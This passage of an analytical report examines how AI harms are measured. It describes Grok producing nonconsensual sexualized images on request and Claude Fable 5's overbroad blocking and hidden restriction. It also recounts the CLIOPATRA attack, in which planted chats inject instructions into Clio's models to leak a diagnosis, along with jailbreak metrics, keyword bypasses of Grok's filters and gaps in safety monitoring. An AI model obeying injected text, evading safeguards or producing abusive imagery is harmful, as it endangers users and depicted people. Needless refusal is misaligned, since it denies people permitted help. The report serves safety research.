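Researchers who study chat logs usually see one conversation at a time. A user who becomes more dependent on a chatbot over six months may have a hundred conversations that each look mild. The logs also don't show what happens after a chat, so Sharma and colleagues could detect a damaged relationship only if the user came back and described it. Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining tools like Clio with user surveys and studies of real-world effects.

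Clio also drops small clusters to protect privacy, so a single catastrophic conversation does not appear in the research results. Anthropic can turn that rule off to look for dangerous users, but this removes some of the privacy protection that makes the research acceptable.

### An attack on Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that this protection can fail. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and gave it real WildChat conversations mixed with invented ones about medical problems. In their test, the attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis.

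Suppose Clio protects privacy by dropping clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker plants 49 near-identical chats that mention the known details. Clio keeps that cluster only if the target's conversation joins it, so if the cluster is published, the attacker learns that the target's conversation is in it. The planted chats also contain instructions that cause Clio's models to include the disease in the published description.

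With Claude models running the system and 1,000 other conversations in the data, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious version made no guess for 83% of targets but was right every time it did guess. The attack got harder as the number of conversations grew, and with 100,000 of them it succeeded for 2% of targets when the attacker knew five symptoms. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, which the researchers tested separately and found unreliable.

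In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from clusters it was about to publish. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. The audit assumed an outside attacker who had only the published results. Anthropic separately considered attackers who plant chats and judged this impractical, because they wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance and most of their chats wouldn't be in the random sample.

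Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or their acquaintances, could know a study's design beforehand, and that malicious actors reportedly already send chatbots huge numbers of automated messages. Sampling still makes it hard to target a particular person. If a study used one conversation in a thousand, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample. The target's own conversation would have only a one in a thousand chance of being sampled. The risk to any one user is probably small, but Anthropic's audit hasn't ruled it out. Raising the minimum cluster size would only mean that the attacker had to plant more chats.

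Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees of privacy instead, the best known of which is differential privacy. It puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues considered it but thought it difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. OpenAI's fixed labels avoid much of the privacy problem, because a count of messages in a preset category contains no free text that could include a diagnosis. However, researchers can't use fixed labels to discover harms that nobody thought to list.

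### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Nearly everything in this section comes from companies studying their own products. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) argues for changing that. Companies that publish usage data tend to answer their own questions, and the public datasets don't represent typical use.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three groups design their own studies: one at Stanford, one at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. In over half of its sample, the Stanford group found people delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo, though earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In early results, the Oxford group found that users were more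 positive when Claude was warmer, but this is only a correlation.

The contracts let the groups publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic's review covered only privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that could help people break its rules. Before handing over the data, it removed or edited clusters covering less than 5% of conversations in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. But Anthropic chose the groups, all of which it already knew, and had the final say over what data to share. The work was slow and expensive, so the company hasn't decided how far to expand it.

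A bigger limitation is that the researchers couldn't check the answers to the questions they chose. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters, and nobody could read the conversations to find out. Volunteers could donate their own Claude conversations, which people could label by hand and compare with the tool's answers. Volunteers aren't typical users, but their conversations would resemble Claude's traffic more closely than those in WildChat, which are with OpenAI's models.

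## Measuring jailbreaks in live use

Logs are a weaker guide to how often people attempt jailbreaks than to how often they talk about something like a breakup. People attempting a jailbreak often try to hide it from the provider's software, which people talking about a breakup usually don't do.

What to count is also less obvious. Suppose a person copies a prompt from a forum and tries it 20 times. Three replies answer a question the model should have refused, and one of the three is accurate and detailed enough to help with something harmful. The provider could record 20 attempts, three successes, one success that gives real help, one method, or one user. If engineers block the prompt nine days later, the provider could also record how long the method worked.

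The number of jailbreak attempts mostly reflects how many people are curious and how persistent they are. The number of distinct methods is more useful to the engineers who have to block them. Counting the jailbreaks that gave someone real help comes closest to measuring actual harm, but it is also the hardest count to make, because an expert has to compare each reply with what the person could have found elsewhere.

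*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) uses a survey to measure how many chatbot users have tried a jailbreak. Its figures imply that 228 of roughly 900 users, about a quarter, had done so. Many of them wanted to test the limits, have some fun, or get information that the chatbot had refused to give. If most of them tried it only once or twice, jailbreaks could still be a tiny share of conversations.

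### Why a test score is not a rate in use

Developers usually publish jailbreak success rates from a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which filter Claude's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate in testing from 86% to 4.4%. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes a "Resilience Gap", which compares a model's safety with and without jailbreak attempts. Such tests are good for comparing two safeguards, since both face the same attacks, but the mix of people and requests in live use is different and keeps changing.

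Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 jailbreak attempts in a week. Casual users make 9,000 of them with old prompts that work 1% of the time, and skilled users make the other 1,000, of which 30% work. That gives 390 successes, a rate of 3.9%. The next week the safeguards are the same, but an old prompt becomes popular and casual attempts rise to 99,000. There are now 1,290 successes, but the rate has fallen to 1.3%.

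People can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt can therefore look reassuringly low even when the rate among users who keep trying is high.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pooled public chat logs and counted a jailbreak as successful if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. That rule could count a rude joke as a success and would miss polite instructions for something dangerous. Some of the logs came from hacking events and a site where people shared their wildest chats, but even in those logs, most of the conversations the researchers read were not jailbreak attempts.

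### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | Good for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums | New methods and how long they circulate | How many people use them; methods kept private |
| Published or donated chat logs | Conversations that outsiders can read and check | People who would never share a jailbreak; often, current models |
| Provider logs | Attempts, accounts and blocks on a large scale | Whatever the detectors miss; what people do with the answer |
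| Bug bounties | Methods that work on the current model | How often anyone else uses them |
| Outside testers | The effort a skilled attacker needs | How many attackers make that effort |

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early collection, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The 14 sources included Reddit, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. This percentage can't be converted into a rate of jailbreak attempts on ChatGPT, because it covers only prompts that people posted.

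Most people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts, 79% shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters. More than 90% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger clusters lasted 208 days and spread across about seven sources. Five prompts got forbidden answers at least 95% of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

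However, a prompt can stay online long after it stops working. When the researchers retested their prompts on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% worked less than 10% of the time, although variants of the strongest prompts still worked. A prompt can also disappear from the data because a website shut down or stopped updating. The collection probably also underrepresents more careful attackers, since some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly in case the companies noticed.

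The success rates also cover some fairly mild requests. Shen and colleagues tested 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy then prohibited. Political lobbying had the highest success rate across six models, 85.5%, but models often answered those questions without any jailbreak.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Newer studies often measure the time or money an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. UKTN (2025) reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful requests, rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable.

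A single figure per model hides a lot of variation. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took the institute's team about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Models that scored higher on capability tests were not much harder to jailbreak. Davies credits companies' investment in safeguards for improved resistance to jailbreaks, so there is little reason to expect the next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

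The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's tools. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, after a new technique made jailbreaks easier to discover. The measured effort can fall because testers get faster, even if the safeguards are as strong as before.

Measurements of jailbreaks can differ widely, as they did for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. CNAS, citing the model's system card, writes that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty, found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on the first day. Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that nobody had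 found a universal jailbreak by June 30. In July, the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood the tests.

These results can all be right because 0DIN counted methods, FAR.AI priced reliable help with serious attacks, and the UK institute measured how long experts took. Anthropic had also strengthened its safeguards by the time FAR.AI published. 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. This trend looks encouraging, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days, which cut the testing short, and Hall calls 11 a minimum. Developers have also had the most time to block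 known jailbreaks.

### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

In another jailbreak, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so the jailbreak apparently gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models, because a jailbreak can succeed without adding to what attackers can already do.

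Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. In one example, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

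This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it is less suitable for tracking danger over time, because ratings fall as other tools improve. If every company released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them would add little to what users could already do, so its rating would be low.

### Live classifiers and false refusals

The main safeguard in these cases is classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies during the conversation. When one detects something prohibited, the system blocks the reply or passes the request to a less capable model. Account-level review is slower and looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can find someone who spreads a harmful project over weeks of innocent-looking questions. A September threat report by Anthropic (2026) describes such cases and estimates how much AI added to each attacker's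 speed, scale and depth. These estimates come close to measuring how much AI helped the attackers in practice, but selected cases can't show how often such misuse occurs.

Stricter classifiers catch more jailbreaks but also block more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably fine, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier it added after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more routine coding and debugging.

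The safeguards disrupted legitimate use more in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so people asking about symptoms or lab results got a weaker model. An update in August cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The announcement doesn't give the original number, so readers can't tell how many remain. It reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't give a figure for how many it misses.

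To measure false refusals, a provider can have people review a random sample of blocked requests. Complaints also help, but only if users know that a safeguard affected their request. Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on work related to developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it later apologized and agreed to make the restriction visible. Until then, a user who got a worse answer could not tell that a safeguard was the cause.

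False refusals can also inflate the count of attempted jailbreaks. A nurse who rewords a blocked question about a toxin three times may look much like someone attempting a jailbreak in the log.

### What a quiet log can mean

A provider that logs few jailbreaks may be facing few, or its detectors may be missing them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and didn't update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If there were 1,000 jailbreaks every month, the detector would log 998 at first and 945 by the end. A manager might conclude that jailbreaks had fallen by 5%, when the detector was missing 55 a month instead of 2.

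Retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept it from missing many jailbreaks. But the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it, so a detector in live use might deteriorate faster. They would have preferred to test on providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions made that impossible.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic is unusually open about the same problem. It knew of no public universal jailbreak of its most protected models since May 2025. Contractors who search private forums had found none either, but the company found it "hard to say" whether there were none or the contractors hadn't got into the right forums. Its bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 and averages more than 100 active testers a month, did turn up jailbreaks in that period, so the lack of public jailbreaks was poor evidence that none existed.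 Fixing the ones the bounty found took longer than Anthropic had hoped.

In May 2025, Anthropic planned to search past conversations with more powerful classifiers than it could run live, which might have shown how often people were discovering jailbreaks. By February it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough". That may be reasonable for a team that has to choose what to fix, but it left the company with less evidence about how often its live classifiers fail. Anthropic later listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards.

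A log can also show no jailbreaks because logging was off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from The Next Web, describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Claude. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

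That is fairly reassuring, although The Next Web mentions no human check of the transcripts that the model didn't flag.

A provider can test its logs by sending in requests that should trigger an alarm. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to check that all three block the same content. One stated aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to find out whether its monitoring detects the testers. But such checks cover only the systems someone thought to include, and the February report didn't cover the contractor platforms.

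### Whether good-faith testers should have legal protection

Outsiders are more likely to look where the company didn't. For example, a government team found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Government teams have permission to look for jailbreaks, but an independent researcher who does the same may be breaking the terms of service.

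A review of seven leading developers, summarized by Stanford HAI, found that none gave comprehensive protection to outside research. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker adds that researchers without connections to the big labs worry about losing their accounts and their chances of a job there. Under the proposed safe harbor, as the Knight First Amendment Institute describes it, companies would promise not to punish good-faith research even if it embarrassed them, and researchers would promise to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

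An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and the two may look identical in a log. Companies can avoid this problem by registering testers in advance, as bug bounties do. But Anthropic's bounty requires a confidentiality agreement and limits testers to eight questions about biology. It is a good way to find flaws in one safeguard, but it is poorly suited to finding harms the company hasn't thought of. A fairer rule would judge testers mainly by what they did, such as whether they reported the flaw promptly and kept dangerous output private, and would let them appeal a suspension.

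US law leaves testers with some risk whatever the companies decide. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI research, although it and the Justice Department both recognized the gap. Some kinds of testing could still violate the ban on bypassing digital locks or the main federal anti-hacking law. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a standard authorization that companies can adopt from HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounty. It should help researchers who test participating companies' systems, but not those who test other companies', and a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors.

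## Tracing deepfakes after they leave the generator

When someone gets past a chatbot's safeguards, the provider's log at least contains the prompt and the reply. With a deepfake, the log covers only its creation, and the harm comes later, usually to someone who wasn't using the tool.

Suppose a boy copies a photograph from a classmate's profile, uses an app to turn it into a fake nude, and sends the result to a group chat. The company behind the app could record both pictures, but nothing in them shows whether she agreed. The chat service carries the picture but can't examine it if the messages are encrypted. Someone reposts it on a public social network, which could log the post, the number of views, and whether the file matches one it has removed before. Three days later the girl hears about it from a friend and complains. Her complaint may be the first record that links the picture to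 the person it hurt. The network deletes the post and records the time, but it can't remove the copies on her classmates' phones.

Anyone measuring how common deepfakes are has to choose whether to count images, posts, complaints or removals, and none of these counts gives the number of people harmed.

### How Grok came to post millions of images

The best-documented case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it through a chat window on Musk's social network X, through a separate website and app, or by tagging the @Grok account in a thread. Only the tagged account's answers are public by default.

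The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes the changes to Grok's image editing. By about April 2025, users could tell @Grok to edit pictures, and in July xAI gave it a new model that better preserved people's faces. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the network, including other people's. Clicking it took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then download or post it. Within days, users had found that harmless-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss" got past the safeguards. The companies say they started investigating on December 28.

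The biggest surge came a few days after the button's release. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The timing suggests that publicity drove the surge in public images, so a company that monitored for harm only just after its own releases could have stopped too early. The button may have caused harm that these figures leave out, because it sent people to the website, where outsiders couldn't count the results.

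*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, shows how strangers used Grok's public account to alter people's pictures. In 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok, 97.5% of the replies calling on it came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure covers every kind of request, and about a quarter or more of the posts asked for images. Bouchaud also found teenagers who had asked Grok for something innocent, such as showing them as a ballerina, after which other users asked for sexual versions in the replies and Grok produced them.

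### How a sample of 20,000 became three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between December 29 and January 8. It used an AI tool to decide which were sexualized, then scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts, which imply a total of about 4.62 million:

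sexualized images = (12,995 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

sexualized images of children = (101 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

If the sample was random, sampling error would shift the first estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The second estimate is based on 101 images, so the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. These ranges account only for sampling error, and several other sources of error could matter more.

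One limitation of the estimate is its definition of "sexualized", which included photorealistic people in swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which made the estimate, also didn't look at the prompts. It therefore couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist, and the estimate doesn't show how many images were made without consent. Yet the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a summary labeled "AI generated" and describes all three million images as non-consensual.

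A researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied roughly 500 posts, and the Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters of them were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Applying that share to CCDH's figure of three million would be unreliable, because the smaller study counted requests while CCDH counted images, and the two samples may represent different mixes of users.

The AI tool's mistakes matter much more for the estimate about children than for the overall one. If the tool wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images in the sample, it would produce about 50 false cases, half of the 101. Only people checking the flagged images can rule this out. Bouchaud did this kind of check on a separate collection of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Google's Gemini model judged that 2% of them, about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud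 reviewed these by hand and identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

The estimate could also be too low. It would miss any of the worst posts that X or its users deleted before CCDH collected its sample, and it excludes images people made privately on the website and app.

Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used a different method. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41% or more, or at least 1.8 million images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites an early estimate by the AI-detection company Copyleaks. Here are all four estimates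 as hourly rates.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | December 31 | Nonconsensual sexualized images in the stream it observed | About 60 |
| Genevieve Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 |
| New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 8,300 |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women, men or children | About 11,400 |

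The last three figures agree fairly well, given their different definitions and dates. The Copyleaks figure is far lower, but Copyleaks described its estimate as conservative and counted a narrower category in the part of the stream it could see, so the difference between 60 and 11,400 can't be read as growth.

None of these estimates counts people. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, and CIR's *Grok'd* reports that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse on January 7. The number of people depicted is harder to find. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite a study of Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums of its kind. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. A similar count for Grok would show whether its users targeted many women a few times each or fewer women repeatedly.

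Outsiders could measure all this only because @Grok posted in public and companies sold data on its posts, and even that access is fragile. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexual images on the network. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting X data. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

### What xAI's restrictions changed

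On January 8, X limited @Grok's image generation to paying users. On January 14, it announced that the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by January 13 and 14.

That is good evidence of a real drop on X, since the group asked the same question about the same account both times. The cause is less clear. Most of the second sample probably predates the January 14 announcement, and limiting the feature to subscribers also changed who was making requests. Some users may have moved to requests that the measure only partly catches. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

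The restrictions on the public account didn't extend to Grok's app and website. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and Reuters didn't conclude that anything had changed.

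The reporters wrote their prompts to probe for failures, so 82% isn't the rate in ordinary use, but it does show that Grok would still do this when asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time. CIR also says that rival tools with basic safeguards have been "far less visibly abused at scale". That is weak evidence, because ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures on a public feed where researchers can count them. The refusals that Reuters recorded are more convincing.

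Deleting the pictures has also been difficult. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15. Even after posts came down, anyone with the direct link could still open the image files. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

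The companies provided little data of their own. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes Grok had made, X replied that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That number can't be compared with three million, because it covers only one country, a narrower class of images, and posts that someone reported. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes from the separate app and website. The commissioner concluded in June that the companies had added layers of safeguards but hadn't shown that they worked, and left the case unresolved. xAI would have had a stronger answer if it had started grading a random sample of outputs when it released the feature.

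### Regulators' cases, still open

Eleven months after the surge, neither the UK nor the EU has reached a final decision. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its investigation in January. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026) and had narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints. X had changed its age checks by then, and Ofcom continues to monitor them. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology firms in general that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

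The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. Omitting Grok is the same error as leaving a row out of a map of the system, but in this case the law required the map.

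Some governments acted faster. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks after xAI announced its changes. In mid-January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The Canadian commissioner, who can't issue binding orders or fines, used the case to ask for both powers. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted some of the commissioner's recommendations.

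### Whether the abuse is growing or people are finding more of it

For the trend beyond Grok, people often use figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts find and assess child sexual abuse material. It confirmed 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

A count like this depends on both how hard people look and how much there is to find. If a hotline's analysts confirm ten AI videos among 1,000 reports one year and 60 among 3,000 the next, the count rises sixfold, but the share of reports only doubles. One forum or large collection can also add thousands of files in a day. The count can also understate growth, because as AI video improves, analysts may mistake more of it for ordinary footage.

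Still, if the supply of these videos had stayed constant, the foundation would have had to search hundreds of times more to produce this rise. Video generators also improved greatly over those two years. This evidence suggests that AI abuse videos became much more common, though probably not by exactly the ratio of the two counts. To measure the trend, the analysts would need to search the same kinds of places for the same number of hours each year and apply the same definition.

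Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share such images of them. Thorn, a US child-protection nonprofit, found in 2025 that about 6% of Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. The difference could come from age, country, year or wording, so the two figures don't establish a trend. Surveys miss people who don't know that a picture of them exists, and at rates this low, a small share of careless answers can noticeably inflate the result. The Unicef figure of 1.2 million children also comes from asking children directly, so it has the same weaknesses.

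A third approach is to count the tools for making deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, made to depict particular real people, on model-sharing sites. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the variants targeted women, from celebrities to people with small followings on Instagram. Making a variant can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

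Download counts are some of the only evidence about abuse that no provider can log, but they don't measure how many images people make. One person might never open the file, while another might use it to make ten thousand pictures. Some of the model variants may also have produced nothing sexual. If a site bans these models, the count will fall even if people keep using the copies they saved.

### Labels, watermarks, detectors and matching

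Four techniques could make a picture easier to trace once it leaves the generator.

**Provenance labels** are signed records attached to a file that describe what made it and who edited it. The main standard, C2PA, can show if someone has tampered with the record, but it can't help if the record is gone, and a screenshot or upload often removes it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with such a label to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. A missing label also proves nothing, since most real photographs don't have one.

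**Watermarks** are patterns that a generator hides in the picture itself, so they can survive a screenshot. Heavy editing can weaken them, and usually only software from the company that added them can read them reliably. People who run an open-weight model can often delete the step that adds the watermark.

**Detectors** look for traces of AI in a file that has no label or mark. They do well on test sets but much worse on fakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025), collected images, video and audio that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A drop of that size leaves a detector that had scored near 1 little better than guessing, which scores 0.5. Commercial detectors did better but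 still fell short of human forensic analysts.

Those detectors and the generators they were tested on are now old. More recently, NewsGuard tested chatbots, which many people now ask whether a clip is real. In results published in January 2026, Grok failed to identify 95% of videos from OpenAI's Sora with the visible watermark removed, ChatGPT failed on 92.5%, and Gemini on 78%. These results don't show how well the best specialized detectors perform today, but they do show that asking a chatbot, a user's quickest check, is unreliable.

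**Image matching** finds copies of a known picture, whether or not the picture is fake. Software reduces the picture to a short code, called a hash, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the file. Platforms compare new uploads with a list of these hashes. Services such as StopNCII let victims create the hash on their own phones and share only that, so nobody else has to see the picture. Matching works well against copies, but only if the victim has the image and only on platforms that take part. It does little about new images. If 50 strangers each ask Grok to alter the same photograph, they produce 50 different pictures, and the hash of one may not match the other 49.

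The first three techniques all deal with whether something is artificial, which was hardly in doubt with Grok. The images came from an account named after the chatbot and appeared under the victim's own post. Viewers would have learned nothing new from even a perfect label, and it wouldn't have made the images less humiliating. A moderator needs to know whether the person shown is real and whether they agreed, and no detector can determine either from the image alone.

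Labels matter more where the harm depends on people being fooled. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, including some in which AI-made versions of public figures claim to have profited from an investment. The Commission writes that millions of scam advertisements had received billions of views in the EU, but it doesn't say how many used deepfakes. A label that reached viewers in time might protect both the people impersonated and the people who would otherwise lose money.

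Labels also help researchers count generated images, even when they don't help the victim. Researchers could measure Grok's output on X because the account name showed where each image came from. If every generator left a durable mark, researchers could also count the pictures that people make in private and post elsewhere.

### What the new laws record and remove

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required social networks and similar sites to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

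A deadline gives platforms a reason to record when each request arrived and when the image came down, which would let an auditor measure how many removals were late, but the act doesn't make platforms publish these figures. The 48 hours also begin only when the victim complains, so the picture in the schoolgirl example could stay up for five days without anyone breaking the rule. And if platforms remove doubtful pictures to be safe, the number of removals will overstate the amount of abuse.

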